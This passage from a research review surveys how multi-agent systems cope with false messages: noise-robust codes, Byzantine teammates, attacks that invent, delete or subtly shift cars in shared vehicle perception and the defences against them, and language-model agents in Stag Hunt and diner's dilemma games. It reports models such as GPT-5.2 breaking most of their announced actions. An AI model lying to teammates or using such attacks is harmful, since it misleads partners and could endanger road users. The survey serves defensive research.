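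Using fewer messages can reduce the harm from lies if the agent chooses well when to listen. Suppose the agent's sensor is 90% accurate on clear days and 50% accurate on smoky ones, and half of all days are smoky, so its average accuracy is 70%. If the agent asks a perfect scout only on smoky days, it succeeds 95% of the time when the scout is honest and 45% when the scout always lies. If it follows the scout on a random half of days instead, those rates fall to 85% and 35%. But the agent has to know when its sensor is unreliable, and an attacker can wait for smoke or create it before lying.

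Cutting messages can also remove the redundancy that protects a team. Take three scouts that are each 90% accurate when honest. If one of them always lies, a majority vote succeeds 81% of the time. If the team saves bandwidth by letting only one randomly chosen scout speak, success falls to 60%, because the liar speaks a third of the time. When all three scouts are honest, the same restriction lowers success only from 97.2% to 90%.

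In the two-fighter battle, NDQ teams trained with MA3C were more robust than those trained without it, so sending only useful information did not protect teams enough by itself.

### Messages that survive noise

Redundancy can also be built into a single message. In Herm, the system of Song and colleagues, every object, attribute and value has its own random list of numbers, usually 64 to 256 of them. Long random lists are almost unrelated to each other, so a receiver can easily tell them apart. Herm combines the lists in two ways. Binding, written ⊗, turns a pair such as "wing" and "west" into a new list that resembles neither. Bundling adds several lists into one that resembles all of them. The large drone's report might be

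survivor ⊗ (wing ⊗ west + floor ⊗ second)

To find the wing, the receiver reverses the binding with "survivor" and "wing", then picks the value whose list is most similar to the result.

Each fact is spread over the whole list, so a receiver can still recognise it after some of the numbers have changed. Song and colleagues show that if a message combines n facts, each a list of D numbers, its similarity to each fact averages 1/√n, with a standard deviation of about 1/√D. With four facts and 256 numbers, the similarity is about 0.5 for a fact in the message and about 0 for an unrelated one, give or take 0.06. With 16 facts and 64 numbers, the similarities are about 0.25 and 0, give or take 0.125, so the receiver will sometimes confuse the two.

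They also added this coding to MAIC, whose agents send each other lists of action values. The table gives success rates in per cent. At a noise level of 1, the noise's standard deviation equals the average of the messages' largest values.

| Task and message format | No noise | Noise level 1 | Noise level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, ordinary MAIC | 100 | 58.4 | 20.0 |
| Hallway, coded in 1,024 numbers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
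| StarCraft, ordinary MAIC | 78.8 | 50.2 | 16.6 |
| StarCraft, coded in 1,024 numbers | 70.6 | 69.5 | 34.6 |

In Hallway, the coding removed the effect of noise without reducing clean success. In StarCraft, it helped a great deal when there was noise, but it reduced clean success by about 8 points because the longer lists of values were harder to decode accurately.

Evidence for the full Herm system is less clear. In a foraging task on an 11-by-11 grid, its success rate fell from 96.1% without noise to 81.8% at noise level 2. A version with a neural encoder instead of the symbolic code fell from 74.3% to 60.3%. The symbolic code improved performance at every noise level in this task. It did not reduce the loss from noise, which was about 14 points for both versions.

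Song and colleagues also used the receiver's network to calculate harmful changes to each message. The strongest one-step attack reduced Herm's success rate only from 100% to 92.7% in a Hallway task, but from 79.0% to 25.1% in one StarCraft battle and from 67.2% to 18.6% in another.

### A well-formed lie

All these tests alter an honest message. The coding ensures that the receiver gets what the sender transmitted, even if the message is a lie. If the large drone lies by encoding "east" instead of "west", the small drone decodes "east".

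An interceptor that knows the code doesn't need to make a large change either. If a message of length 1 bundles four facts, replacing one fact with another moves the message a distance of √(2/4), or about 0.71. Random noise of the same size, spread over 256 numbers, would typically shift each similarity score by only about 0.04, too little to hide a fact that scores 0.5. A code can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still fail against a much smaller change that an attacker chooses.

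Readable messages might still help a defender. A receiver that can read "the survivor is in the east wing" could compare that claim with other reports, which is harder with a learned code that has no dictionary. But another defence would have to make that comparison.

### Learning that a teammate may be Byzantine

Agents can also learn whom to trust from how their teammates behave. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains agents that don't know which of their teammates, if any, is Byzantine, meaning that an adversary chooses its actions. Every agent gets a random hidden type at the start of each run, either cooperative or Byzantine, and the cooperative agents have to infer their teammates' types from what they observe.

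The simpler approach, *ex ante* robustness, looks for a policy that does well on average over the types the agents might face:

max over π of E[min V_θ], with θ drawn from p(θ)

V_θ is the team's expected return when the types are θ, and the minimum is over the adversary's policies. *Ex interim* robustness replaces the fixed probabilities p(θ) with p(θ | H), an agent's belief after observing the history H. An agent can then cooperate closely with teammates that seem honest and guard against one that does not.

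Suppose a soldier thinks there is a 10% chance that a teammate is Byzantine. A cooperative teammate would fail to join an attack 10% of the time, and a Byzantine one 70% of the time. The soldier's belief that the teammate is Byzantine rises to 84% after two failures and 97% after three. In practice agents don't know these probabilities, so Li and colleagues train a network to estimate whether each teammate is Byzantine, using the true types as labels during training.

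Given enough time, the ex interim policy provably does at least as well against the worst adversary as the ex ante policy, because beliefs converge on the true types. But in a run of limited length, an adversary can avoid suspicion by cooperating until a decisive moment, like the scout that tells the truth about four doors and lies about the fifth.

The researchers tested the method on a simple matrix game, a foraging task and a StarCraft battle of four soldiers against three. After training each team, they froze its policy and trained a new adversary to control one member, repeating this for each member. The ex interim teams came close to the highest reward achievable under attack and did as well as teams that knew the true types.

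When all agents were honest, the ex interim teams performed about as well as teams trained by MAPPO, the same underlying algorithm without this protection. Li and colleagues report this comparison in graphs without exact values, so a small drop in performance may not be visible. Over a wider set of disturbances, including random actions and altered observations, the ex interim teams' average reward was about 6% higher than the baselines' in the first two tasks and 25% higher in StarCraft.

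The StarCraft battles also show that actions can mislead much as messages do. In one ex ante team, the adversary stepped forward, and two damaged soldiers retreated as if it were coming to help. Their retreat exposed another weak soldier, which the enemy killed at once.

However, the agents in these experiments don't exchange messages, so their good performance without attackers doesn't show that the method preserves the benefit of communication. An agent could use its beliefs about its teammates to decide how much weight to give their messages. But a Byzantine agent might act cooperatively and lie only in its messages, and an agent whose beliefs were trained on physical behaviour alone could miss the lies.

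## Do the defences work for vehicles and robots that share what they sense?

In *collaborative perception*, vehicles or robots combine their sensor data so that each can detect objects outside its own view. For example, if a truck blocks the view of a car waiting to turn, a car on the far side of the junction could tell it whether another car is coming. Researchers tested most of the earlier defences in games with simple observations. Road vehicles are a harder test because they share far more data, often have only about a tenth of a second to process it, and can hurt people if they act on a mistake.

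### What vehicles share

Vehicles can share data at three stages of processing. In early fusion they send raw data, usually from LiDAR, a laser scanner that records surrounding surfaces as a cloud of points. In late fusion each vehicle detects objects by itself and sends only the position and size of a box around each object. In intermediate fusion each vehicle sends a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that its neural network computes from the raw data. The receiver combines the maps and runs the rest of the network on the result.

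Raw data takes a lot of bandwidth. Boxes take very little but lose detail, such as a few laser points on a half-hidden cyclist who can be recognised only by combining them with another car's points. Feature maps are smaller than raw data and keep much of this detail, which is why much recent research uses them.

Shared feature values are also hard to check because they have no obvious meaning. Even two networks trained on the same data for the same task can produce completely different features. Point clouds and bounding boxes are easier to check. A fake point cloud has to obey the physics of a laser beam, which stops at the first surface it hits, and a receiver can compare a box with its own detections. Digital signatures don't help if the attacker owns a legitimate car.

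As with the scouts, the most useful reports are often the hardest to cross-check. If only the far car can see an oncoming car, the far car's message could prevent a crash, but the waiting car has nothing to compare that message with.

### One false feature map

In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked V2VNet, a system in which vehicles share feature maps. They started from LiDAR logs from real roads and simulated what other vehicles in each scene would have seen. One vehicle then changed each number in its feature map by at most 0.1, choosing the changes to cause as many detection errors as possible. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

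The table shows *average precision*, a score out of 100 that falls when the system misses objects or reports false ones. In each pair, the first score is with only honest messages and the second is with one attacker. The number of vehicles includes the attacker.

| How the receiver combines the maps | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.1 / 0.9 | 89.3 / 12.9 | 92.4 / 41.8 |
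| V2VNet's network, using averages | 82.2 / 7.6 | 89.9 / 52.3 | 92.9 / 76.2 |
| The same network, using medians | 82.1 / 12.8 | 87.1 / 67.7 | 90.8 / 86.3 |
| The same network, using a soft median | 82.2 / 21.5 | 89.7 / 61.4 | 92.5 / 85.0 |

The attack was much weaker when there were more honest vehicles. With six vehicles, the soft median raised the score under attack by 9 points and lowered the score without an attack by less than half a point. This is a much better tradeoff than in Mitchell and colleagues' coverage task, where the median removed most of the gain from communication. Tu and colleagues don't report a score for a vehicle on its own, so their results don't show when an attacked vehicle would do better to ignore the other vehicles' messages.

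The attacker also knew the victim's network. When the attacker had to train a substitute network instead, the score with two vehicles fell only to about 72.

Adversarial training worked better than the median. With four vehicles, a network trained against one attacker scored 90.1 on honest messages and 90.0 with one attacker, but 75.3 when all three of the victim's partners attacked. A network trained against three attackers scored 88.5 against three and 89.6 on honest messages, compared with 89.9 for the original network. It probably still used its partners' messages, since even two honest vehicles scored only about 82. The altered maps were still useful because the attackers could change them only slightly.

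### Inventing and deleting cars

In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker a more specific goal than causing a burst of random errors, which is easy to notice. The attacker had to make one false car appear, or one real car disappear, at a chosen place, and do it in real time. It can't see the other vehicles' data for the current scan before it has to send its own, so it computes its changes from one scan and applies them to the next.

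In simulated traffic with three to five connected vehicles, the attacks on raw data and feature maps succeeded in 86% to 99% of scenarios. When vehicles shared boxes, the attacker could add a false car 98.7% of the time but delete a real one only 0.3% of the time, because an honest vehicle's box for the real car stayed on the list. Sharing boxes gives up some accuracy but protects well against deletion if an honest vehicle can see the object.

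Zhang and colleagues also recorded data from three real cars on a closed test track and used the recordings to emulate attacks on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. In one case the attacker invented a car crossing the victim's path, and Apollo stopped to give way to it. In another, the attacker hid a car approaching from behind as the victim pulled out, and Apollo reported a collision.

Their defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), has each vehicle send a second, simpler message, a map that marks the ground around it as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver merges these maps, giving priority to its own, and checks them against the objects it has detected. A car detected on ground that an honest vehicle marked as free is suspicious, and so is road marked as occupied where the system has detected nothing.

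Zhang and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 91.5% with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but their breakdown shows detection rates of 81% to 84% for the main attacks on raw data and feature maps. Smaller objects caused more false alarms, with a rate of about 14% for pedestrians. CAD also needs at least one honest vehicle to see the place in question. In the simulated traffic, honest vehicles together could see 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim, but a car with only one partner nearby would have much less coverage.

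### Looking for partners that agree

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proposes ROBOSAC, a defence that needs no extra messages and no examples of attacks. A car first detects objects using only its own sensors. It then picks a random group of partners, combines their feature maps with its own and detects objects again. If the two sets of detections are similar enough, the car accepts the combined result. Otherwise it tries another group, and if it runs out of tries, it relies on its own sensors.

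Like the message ensemble, ROBOSAC uses subsets of messages, but it doesn't need an honest majority because it checks them against the car's own view. In a test where four of five partners were hostile, the car found the honest one in fewer than five tries on average.

If a share η of the partners is hostile, and the car tries up to N groups of s partners, the chance of finding at least one group without an attacker is

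1 − [1 − (1 − η)ˢ]ᴺ

With η = 0.2, s = 3 and N = 7, this is about 99%. The formula gives slightly too high a figure for small teams. If exactly one of five partners is hostile, only four of the ten groups of three contain no hostile partner, which is 40% rather than the 51% the formula gives. For three tries, the formula gives 88%, an exact count gives 78%, and Li and colleagues measured 77%.

Their main test used 100 frames of simulated data from six vehicles at one junction. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered.

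| Condition | Average precision | Frames in which the car found a clean group |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 63.5 | – |
| Cooperating with five honest partners | 81.3 | – |
| Cooperating with three honest partners | 78.0 | – |
| One attacker, no defence | 39.7 | – |
| One attacker, ROBOSAC, up to 7 tries | 77.3 | 100% |
| One attacker, ROBOSAC, up to 5 tries | 76.6 | 96% |
| One attacker, ROBOSAC, up to 3 tries | 74.8 | 77% |
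| One attacker, ROBOSAC, 1 try | 69.8 | 45% |

Cooperation added 17.8 points. Under attack, an undefended car scored 23.8 points lower than if it had not cooperated, while a defended car still scored 13.8 points higher. Li and colleagues don't report a score for a defended car whose partners are all honest. If it always used three partners, it would score about 78 and keep roughly 81% of the gain from cooperation. They also describe a version of the defence that starts with all partners and uses smaller groups only if the results disagree. With no attackers, it accepted all five partners on the first try, so it should lose almost no accuracy.

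This depends on honest partners not changing what the car detects too much. Suppose a car behind a truck detects two vehicles and its partners reveal six more. Counting the extra boxes as disagreement may make the car reject the information it most needs, but ignoring them lets an attacker add false cars. Changing the threshold made little difference at this junction, with scores between 76.1 and 78.0, but results from one junction aren't enough to tell how often the problem arises in traffic where most of the view is blocked.

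ROBOSAC also did better than adversarial training against an unfamiliar attack. A network trained against one standard attack method scored 75.6 against that method but 43.2 against another, well below the 64.1 that a car scored on its own in the same test. ROBOSAC scored 77.9 and 74.5 against the same two attacks, and a more recent defence, *CP-uniGuard* (2025), scored 80.4 and 80.2. *CP-uniGuard* repeats ROBOSAC's published scores in its comparison. The corresponding score for a fully honest team was 81.8, so there is little room left for improvement on these attacks.

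### The time a defence takes

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a correct result that arrives late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. For this reason, *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) treats a high frame rate as essential for real driving.

On the graphics card that Li and colleagues used, detecting objects without partners took 17 milliseconds, and each try with a group of partners took 27. Seven tries take about 206 milliseconds in total, roughly equal to the 200 milliseconds between scans in their data. Many LiDAR scanners produce ten scans a second, which leaves time for only three tries. With that limit, the score under attack falls from 77.3 to 74.8. The car usually stops earlier, after 2.7 tries on average, but a designer has to plan for the slow cases too.

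A car that keeps the same partners can search once and reuse the group, which raised the speed from 14 to 37 frames a second. But cars at a junction may be together for only a few seconds. Reusing a group also gives an attacker a reason to send honest messages during the search and lie afterwards.

CAD takes 92 milliseconds from start to finish, including about 10 to send the maps. It runs alongside normal detection, so it doesn't delay the first result, but the warning arrives only just before the next scan. Because the maps describe slightly different moments, the receiver also has to move every object to its estimated current position. In tests with added timing errors, CAD detected 60% of false objects with this correction but only 35% without it.

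### Errors too small to notice

ROBOSAC assumes that a harmful message visibly changes the result. In 2023 Li and colleagues knew of no attack that broke this assumption, but they warned that one might appear. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) have since built one in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*. Their attacker shifts the apparent position of a real car by at most half a metre per frame, rather than adding or deleting a car.

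One such shift is harmless, but the victim's software also tracks cars over time and predicts where they will go. A car that seems to drift sideways for several frames appears to be changing lanes. A half-metre shift per frame built up to about 1.4 metres of tracking error, which led to a prediction error of 3 to 5 metres. In a driving simulator, this made the victim brake for no reason in 9 of 12 test cases. In another ten cases, the attacker made an approaching car seem to move away, which increased the risk of collision in four.

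Earlier defences rarely detected these attacks. With false-alarm rates set at 5%, ROBOSAC caught at most 5% of them, no better than random guessing, and CAD caught between 5% and 13%. CAD reacts only when the conflicting area exceeds about 2.7 square metres, and a slightly shifted car mostly overlaps its true position.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose PoseGuard, a defence that checks a few objects instead of the whole scene. It first picks out objects for which a small shift could change how the car should drive. It then clears any object whose combined detection agrees with the car's own sensors. For each remaining object, it compares the vehicles' features in the small area around it and raises an alarm if they differ too much. This takes less than 5 milliseconds.

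The table compares simulated data with data recorded by real vehicles, with feature maps combined the same way for both. The single-frame attacks shift a car by 0.5 to 2 metres, and the sustained attacks shift it by at most 0.5 metres per frame.

| | Simulated data | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Single-frame attack puts the car near the chosen position | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| CAD detects it | 50.3% | 21.5% |
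| PoseGuard detects it | 96.0% | 80.5% |
| Sustained attack brings the predicted path within 3 metres of the victim | 24.5% | 11.1% |
| CAD detects it | 11.0% | 5.5% |
| PoseGuard detects it | 80.0% | 48.9% |

Both defences did worse on recorded data than in simulation. CAD did worse because maps made from real scans disagree even when everyone is honest. The sustained attack was also less dangerous on recorded data, so simulation may overstate both how dangerous the attack is and how well the defences work.

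PoseGuard mainly detects that an attacker has amplified its features to outweigh the honest ones, so an adaptive attacker could evade it by not amplifying them. Without amplification, the single-frame attack on recorded data still succeeded 58% of the time, and PoseGuard caught only 9% of cases. PoseGuard could also raise frequent false alarms. If 5% of checks on honest objects raise an alarm, a car that checks one object ten times a second will get a false alarm every two seconds on average. The first two steps should reduce false alarms, but they can't clear an object that the car's own sensors don't detect.

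### Trusting robots and trusting their reports

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems*, estimate trust in robots and in reported objects together, because a generally reliable robot may still report something that isn't there and a hostile robot may report many real objects. Their system, NeST-Bayes, uses each robot's position and direction of view to work out what it should be able to see. Two robots that report the same object support each other. A robot's failure to report an object within its view counts against the object, the robots that reported it or the robot that missed it.

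A neural network combines this evidence into a score s between 0 and 1 for each robot and each object. The system adds s to a running total α and 1 − s to another total β, both of which start at 1. Trust is α / (α + β). After scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, for example, α is 3, β is 2 and trust is 0.6. The system accepts any robot or object with trust of at least 0.5.

Wang and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with 100 scenarios per setting. The warehouse setting has five four-legged robots, workers who move around, and shelves that block the view.

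| Setting | Accepted objects that are real, no filter | Accepted objects that are real, NeST-Bayes | Real objects kept by NeST-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 15% of robots hostile | 83.3% | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| The same share, cautious liars | 88.3% | 97.0% | 94.4% |
| 40% to 50% of robots hostile | 80.6% | 93.3% | 86.5% |
| Warehouse, two of five hostile | 71.4% | 97.3% | 85.0% |

Cautious liars mostly invent objects that other robots seem to confirm and hide objects that others have missed. NeST-Bayes could barely identify these robots. Of the robots it trusted, 86.5% were honest, compared with 85.1% of all robots. It still removed most of the liars' false objects, which supports judging reports separately from their senders.

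The filter also removes real objects, 15% of them in the warehouse. A robot may seem to contradict an honest report when a worker blocks its view. Losing a report of a falling box could matter more than accepting a false report, so the two percentages don't show whether the filter makes the robots safer. Every scenario included hostile robots, so how often the filter would remove real objects in a fully honest team is unknown.

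An object that only one robot can see keeps its initial trust of exactly 0.5, because no other robot can confirm or contradict it. The acceptance rule keeps such objects, which preserves information that only one robot has but also admits false objects reported where no other robot can see. Raising the threshold slightly would reject the real objects along with the false ones. NeST-Bayes also assumes that robots report their own positions truthfully, since it uses those positions to work out what each robot should see.

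### Removing vehicles from a fleet

*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) studies a fleet in which a central server assigns passengers using the positions that vehicles report. A hostile vehicle claims to be near a passenger, gets the job and never arrives. It can keep the false position close to its true one to avoid suspicion.

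The server estimates whether each reported position is reliable, using a model fitted to real data on GPS spoofing (the faking of satellite positions). It also tracks behaviour, including completed pickups, repeated reassignments and passengers whose requests expire. Small position errors may pass the first check, but repeated missed pickups are harder to hide. A record of them takes time to build up, and passengers suffer in the meantime. BARD-MARL similarly used patterns of behaviour to look for faulty traffic signals.

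The server classifies vehicles as cooperative, suspect or adversarial, and leaves those it considers adversarial out of its plans. This is especially important for planners that simulate the future before each assignment, because they may choose worse assignments than a simpler rule would if their simulations include hostile vehicles collecting passengers. Francos and colleagues found that removing detected vehicles restored stable service and the planner's advantage over the simpler rule. The passenger requests came from real San Francisco taxi data, but the fleet was simulated.

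Removing an honest vehicle by mistake reduces the fleet's capacity. Suppose 90 honest vehicles can each serve four passengers an hour, or 360 in total, and 350 passengers request a ride each hour. If the server wrongly removes 5% of these vehicles, capacity falls to 342 and the queue grows by eight passengers an hour until requests start to expire. Even a very low error rate can have this effect if removal is permanent. If the server checks each vehicle once a minute and has a 0.1% chance of wrongly removing an honest one each time, about 45% of honest vehicles would be gone after ten hours, assuming the mistakes are independent. A fleet that would otherwise remove vehicles permanently therefore needs a way to test them and readmit the honest ones.

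## How do language-model agents respond to false messages?

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a written prompt and acts on its reply. The prompt usually contains the rules of the task and a record of earlier messages and actions. These agents communicate in ordinary language, so they don't need to learn a code, and people can read what they send.

Unlike the two drones, language-model agents usually haven't trained together. Each model relies on the usual meanings of words and on tendencies from its own training, which differ between models. Its parameters stay fixed during a task, but it can still adapt because the record in its prompt shows which agents haven't done what they said they would.

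The survivor's location doesn't depend on what the drones do, but in many tests of language-model agents, the hidden fact is what the other agents are about to choose. The agents use messages to announce their intentions, and nobody can check these until everyone has acted.

### The Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, players choose at the same time whether to hunt a stag or a hare. In one four-player version, everyone earns 10 if all four hunt the stag. If anyone hunts a hare, the stag hunters earn 0. A hare hunter always earns 3.

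A player does better on average by hunting the stag if there is more than a 30% chance that the other three all hunt it too. If they choose independently, each must be at least 67% likely to hunt the stag, since 0.67³ ≈ 0.3. Everyone hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone hunting hares. Cheap talk can help players settle on the better one.

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different language models play this game for three rounds. Without messages, the cooperation rate was 0%. When each agent could broadcast one word before choosing, the rate rose to 96.7%, and the most common word was "stag". With two pairs of models from the same families, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. The word may not explain the whole gain, because the prompt in the messaging version also told agents to use it to coordinate.

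In another game, players contributed tokens to a shared pot and could pay to punish each other. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the lower payoff to agents exploiting and punishing those that signalled cooperation.

### A player that says "stag" and hunts hares

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) added liars to the four-player Stag Hunt. It ran 20 games of five rounds in each condition with the same four models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek). In some games, one or two of the models were replaced by a script that always broadcast "stag" and hunted a hare. In another condition, the script hunted a hare only half the time. Agents could see all the messages, choices and payoffs from earlier rounds.

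The table shows how often the honest agents hunted the stag. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

| Scripted players | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Honest agents' payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 ± 8% | 98% | 91% | 85% | 8.0 |
| One, always hunts hares | 50 ± 4% | 98% | 43% | 38% | 1.5 |
| Two, always hunt hares | 43 ± 7% | 100% | 23% | 33% | 1.7 |
| One, hunts hares half the time | 61 ± 8% | 97% | 62% | 48% | 2.4 |

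When one of the four players was scripted to always hunt hares, the honest agents' stag choices fell from 98% to 43% after one broken promise. Without a scripted player, they fell from 98% to 91%. These choices are a better measure of how the honest agents responded than the group success rate, which has to be 0% with the scripted player because success requires all four to hunt the stag.

Many agents kept hunting a stag they could not catch. An honest agent that always hunted hares would have earned 3 per round, but the honest agents averaged 1.5. The scripted player's actions made the drop from 8.0 to 3 unavoidable, but the further drop to 1.5 came from the honest agents' own choices.

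If the silent agents in the earlier study all hunted hares, as a cooperation rate of 0% suggests, the no-communication baseline is also 3. The communication gain is then 5 points per round, and the margin under attack is −1.5. By the earlier formula, messages would still raise agents' average score if fewer than about 77% of games included such a liar. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different prompts and settings.

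The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the false promise from the effect of hunting hares. Doing so would require a player that hunts hares every round without promising anything.

Continuing to hunt the stag makes more sense when the fourth player keeps its word half the time. If all three honest agents always hunted the stag, they would succeed in half of the rounds and earn 5 per round on average, more than the 3 they would earn by hunting hares. But all four players hunted the stag in only 12 ± 7% of rounds, and the honest agents earned 2.4. As a group, the honest agents kept trying for too long with a player that always lied, and gave up too easily when the player lied only half the time.

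### Some models give up and others persist

These averages combine models that responded differently. El Mir and colleagues call a model *defection-prone* if, in more than half of its games, it hunts only hares after the first betrayal. They call the others *cooperation-persistent*. Mixtral and DeepSeek were defection-prone, while Qwen and Llama were cooperation-persistent.

The defection-prone models earned 2.42 per round, about what an agent averages from one failed stag hunt followed by four hares. The persistent models earned 0.45. In the fifth round of one game, Qwen wrote that another player had consistently hunted hares, but that the repeated friendly words might be a sign of growing trust. It then hunted the stag again.

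The overall figure of 50% is therefore roughly an average of two models that nearly always gave up and two that rarely did. A team with different members could produce a very different figure, so this one doesn't describe language models in general.

A model's type can also depend on the group. In two other four-player line-ups, GPT-4o gave up for good in all 27 games in which it played honestly. In 12 of those games, it hunted hares from the first round, before anyone had broken a promise. It gave up for good in 5 of 11 games in groups of five and 5 of 16 in groups of six, which made it cooperation-persistent in those groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up in all 17 of its games in a group of four but in 8 of 14 in a group of six. The larger groups also contained different models, so the other players may have caused the change rather than the group's size. Mixtral and Qwen kept the same type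 in every group of two to six players.

### Telling agents that they cannot see every message

El Mir and colleagues also limited who could see which messages in games without a scripted liar. In a ring, each agent saw messages from its two neighbours but not from the agent opposite. In a star, one central agent saw every message and the others saw only the central agent's. The prompt described the limit in half of the conditions. The table shows how often all four agents hunted the stag.

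| Messages visible | Agents told about visibility | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70 ± 15% | 100% |
| Ring | 5 ± 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80 ± 13% |

In the ring, agents that were told about the limit almost never succeeded as a group, while agents that weren't told always did. Both groups were missing the same words, so El Mir and colleagues conclude that the missing information did not itself cause the failure. They suggest that agents told about the limit start to worry about the unseen player's intentions.

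However, the two prompts differed in other ways. The version that disclosed the limit also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The silent version left out the number of players and the unseen player's past actions. An agent in the silent ring could therefore have assumed that the group had only three members and that it had heard from all of them.

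These other changes also mattered. In the first row of the table, agents in both conditions could see every message, but the silent version still raised the success rate from 70% to 100%. Disclosure alone therefore can't explain the 95-point difference in the ring. Isolating its effect would require keeping the player count and the rest of the prompt the same and changing only the statement about who sees what.

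The fall from 70% to 5% among agents that knew what they could see is better evidence that a disclosed limit does harm, because those prompts were more alike. The doubt such a limit creates may be hard to resolve. If an agent thinks each neighbour is 98% likely to hunt the stag, hunting it is worthwhile even if the unseen player is only about 31% likely to join in. But the neighbours can't hear each other, so the agent also has to consider whether their doubts will make them hunt hares.

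The models split into the same groups as before. In the ring with disclosure, Llama hunted the stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, compared with 7% for Mixtral and 8% for DeepSeek. Catching the stag requires all four players, so the low rates of Mixtral and DeepSeek made the group fail almost every time.

Adding a liar at the centre of the star further reduced how often honest agents hunted the stag, from 24% to 13%. When the liar was one of the outer players, the figure was 28%, so there was no sign of extra harm.

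It would be risky to conclude that designers should hide such limits from agents, because the high success rates in the silent condition come from games without a scripted liar. El Mir and colleagues do not report a silent ring with one. If an unseen player hunted hares, the others would keep losing the stag without knowing who was responsible.

### Mechanical and behavioural damage

A stag hunt that needs only some of the players can succeed despite a few failures, which makes it easier to see how much damage comes from agents' own choices. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested seven models in groups of up to five agents, with all agents in a group running the same model. In their main setting, at least three of five agents had to hunt the stag for the hunt to succeed. A successful stag hunter earned 4, an unsuccessful one earned 0, and a hare hunter earned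 2 either way.

The agents took turns choosing an action and giving a one-sentence reason, which later agents could read. For agents marked as corrupted, the simulator reversed the choice and had the same model write a reason to match. The reversed choice went into the public record and counted toward the result of the hunt. The other agents didn't know which choices the simulator had reversed.

The researchers measured success separately for the agents' original choices and for the choices after the reversals, which were the ones that counted. As the number of corrupted agents rose from one to four out of five, the success rate fell from 97% to 78% for the original choices and from 97% to 12% for the choices after the reversals.

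Most of this second fall follows directly from the number of choices reversed. If all five agents choose the stag and the simulator reverses two choices, three stag hunters remain and the hunt succeeds. If it reverses three, only two remain and the hunt fails. With four corrupted agents, the group can succeed only if at least two of those four originally choose the hare. Most agents were still choosing the stag, so the 12% success rate doesn't show that they had stopped trusting each other.

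There was probably some behavioural damage too. With three corrupted agents, honest agents earned an average of 1.70 per round, compared with the 3.22 they would have earned if the simulator had carried out everyone's original choices. With four corrupted agents, they earned 1.44. In both cases, like Qwen and Llama in the four-player game, they would have done better to give up on the stag and always hunt hares, which would have earned them 2 per round.

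The experiment has no five-agent groups without corruption, so it doesn't show how much the first corrupted agent changed the others' choices. The 78% figure can't serve as this control because agents made those choices after seeing reversed reports. The experiment also lacks a return without corruption and a no-communication baseline, so we don't know how much communication helped.

The missing control also makes it harder to compare models. Llama-3.1-8b earned less than the other models at several levels of corruption, but it may just be worse at the game. In the available groups without corruption, it averaged 3.56 and GPT-5 mini averaged 3.64, while the other five models earned the maximum of 4.

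The corrupted reports were also not lies in the usual sense. If an agent was recorded as hunting a hare, that choice counted toward the result, so a teammate that believed the record would have predicted the result correctly. The experiment therefore shows how agents respond to teammates that appear to cooperate less, rather than to teammates that say one thing and do another. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the effect of misleading messages would require changing the record without changing the action.

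Agents' choices followed the public record. Going from a record with no stag reports to one with only stag reports raised the probability of choosing the stag by about 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval 42 to 58). A simple rule matched 83% of honest agents' choices across all the settings. It predicts the stag when the share of earlier stag reports is high enough to make the stag the better choice on average. With five players and three needed to catch the stag, that share is about 39%. The match doesn't show that the models calculate such a threshold, because they chose the stag most of the time and a rule that always predicted the stag might also match many of their choices.

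### Promises that models read differently

These agents were not trained together, so even a clear announcement may mean different things to different agents. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents in six games of ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

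No model was consistently honest. In groups running a single model, Claude kept every announcement in one game but broke 62% of them in another. Llama's rate of broken announcements ranged from 10% to 99%, and GPT-5.2 broke 97% in the game where it was least honest.

That game was the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but they all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Groups made up only of Llama agents also broke 98% of their announcements, but they mostly announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 per round, close to the 3.00 they would get if everyone ordered the cheap meal. GPT-5.2 agents converged on the expensive meal and earned 2.00. Groups that break most of their announcements can therefore do well or badly.

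The differences did more harm in mixed groups. One Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced it, but the others ordered the expensive one whatever Llama announced. Llama did even worse when it spoke last, earning 0.23 among the GPT-5.2 agents, even though it had more information.

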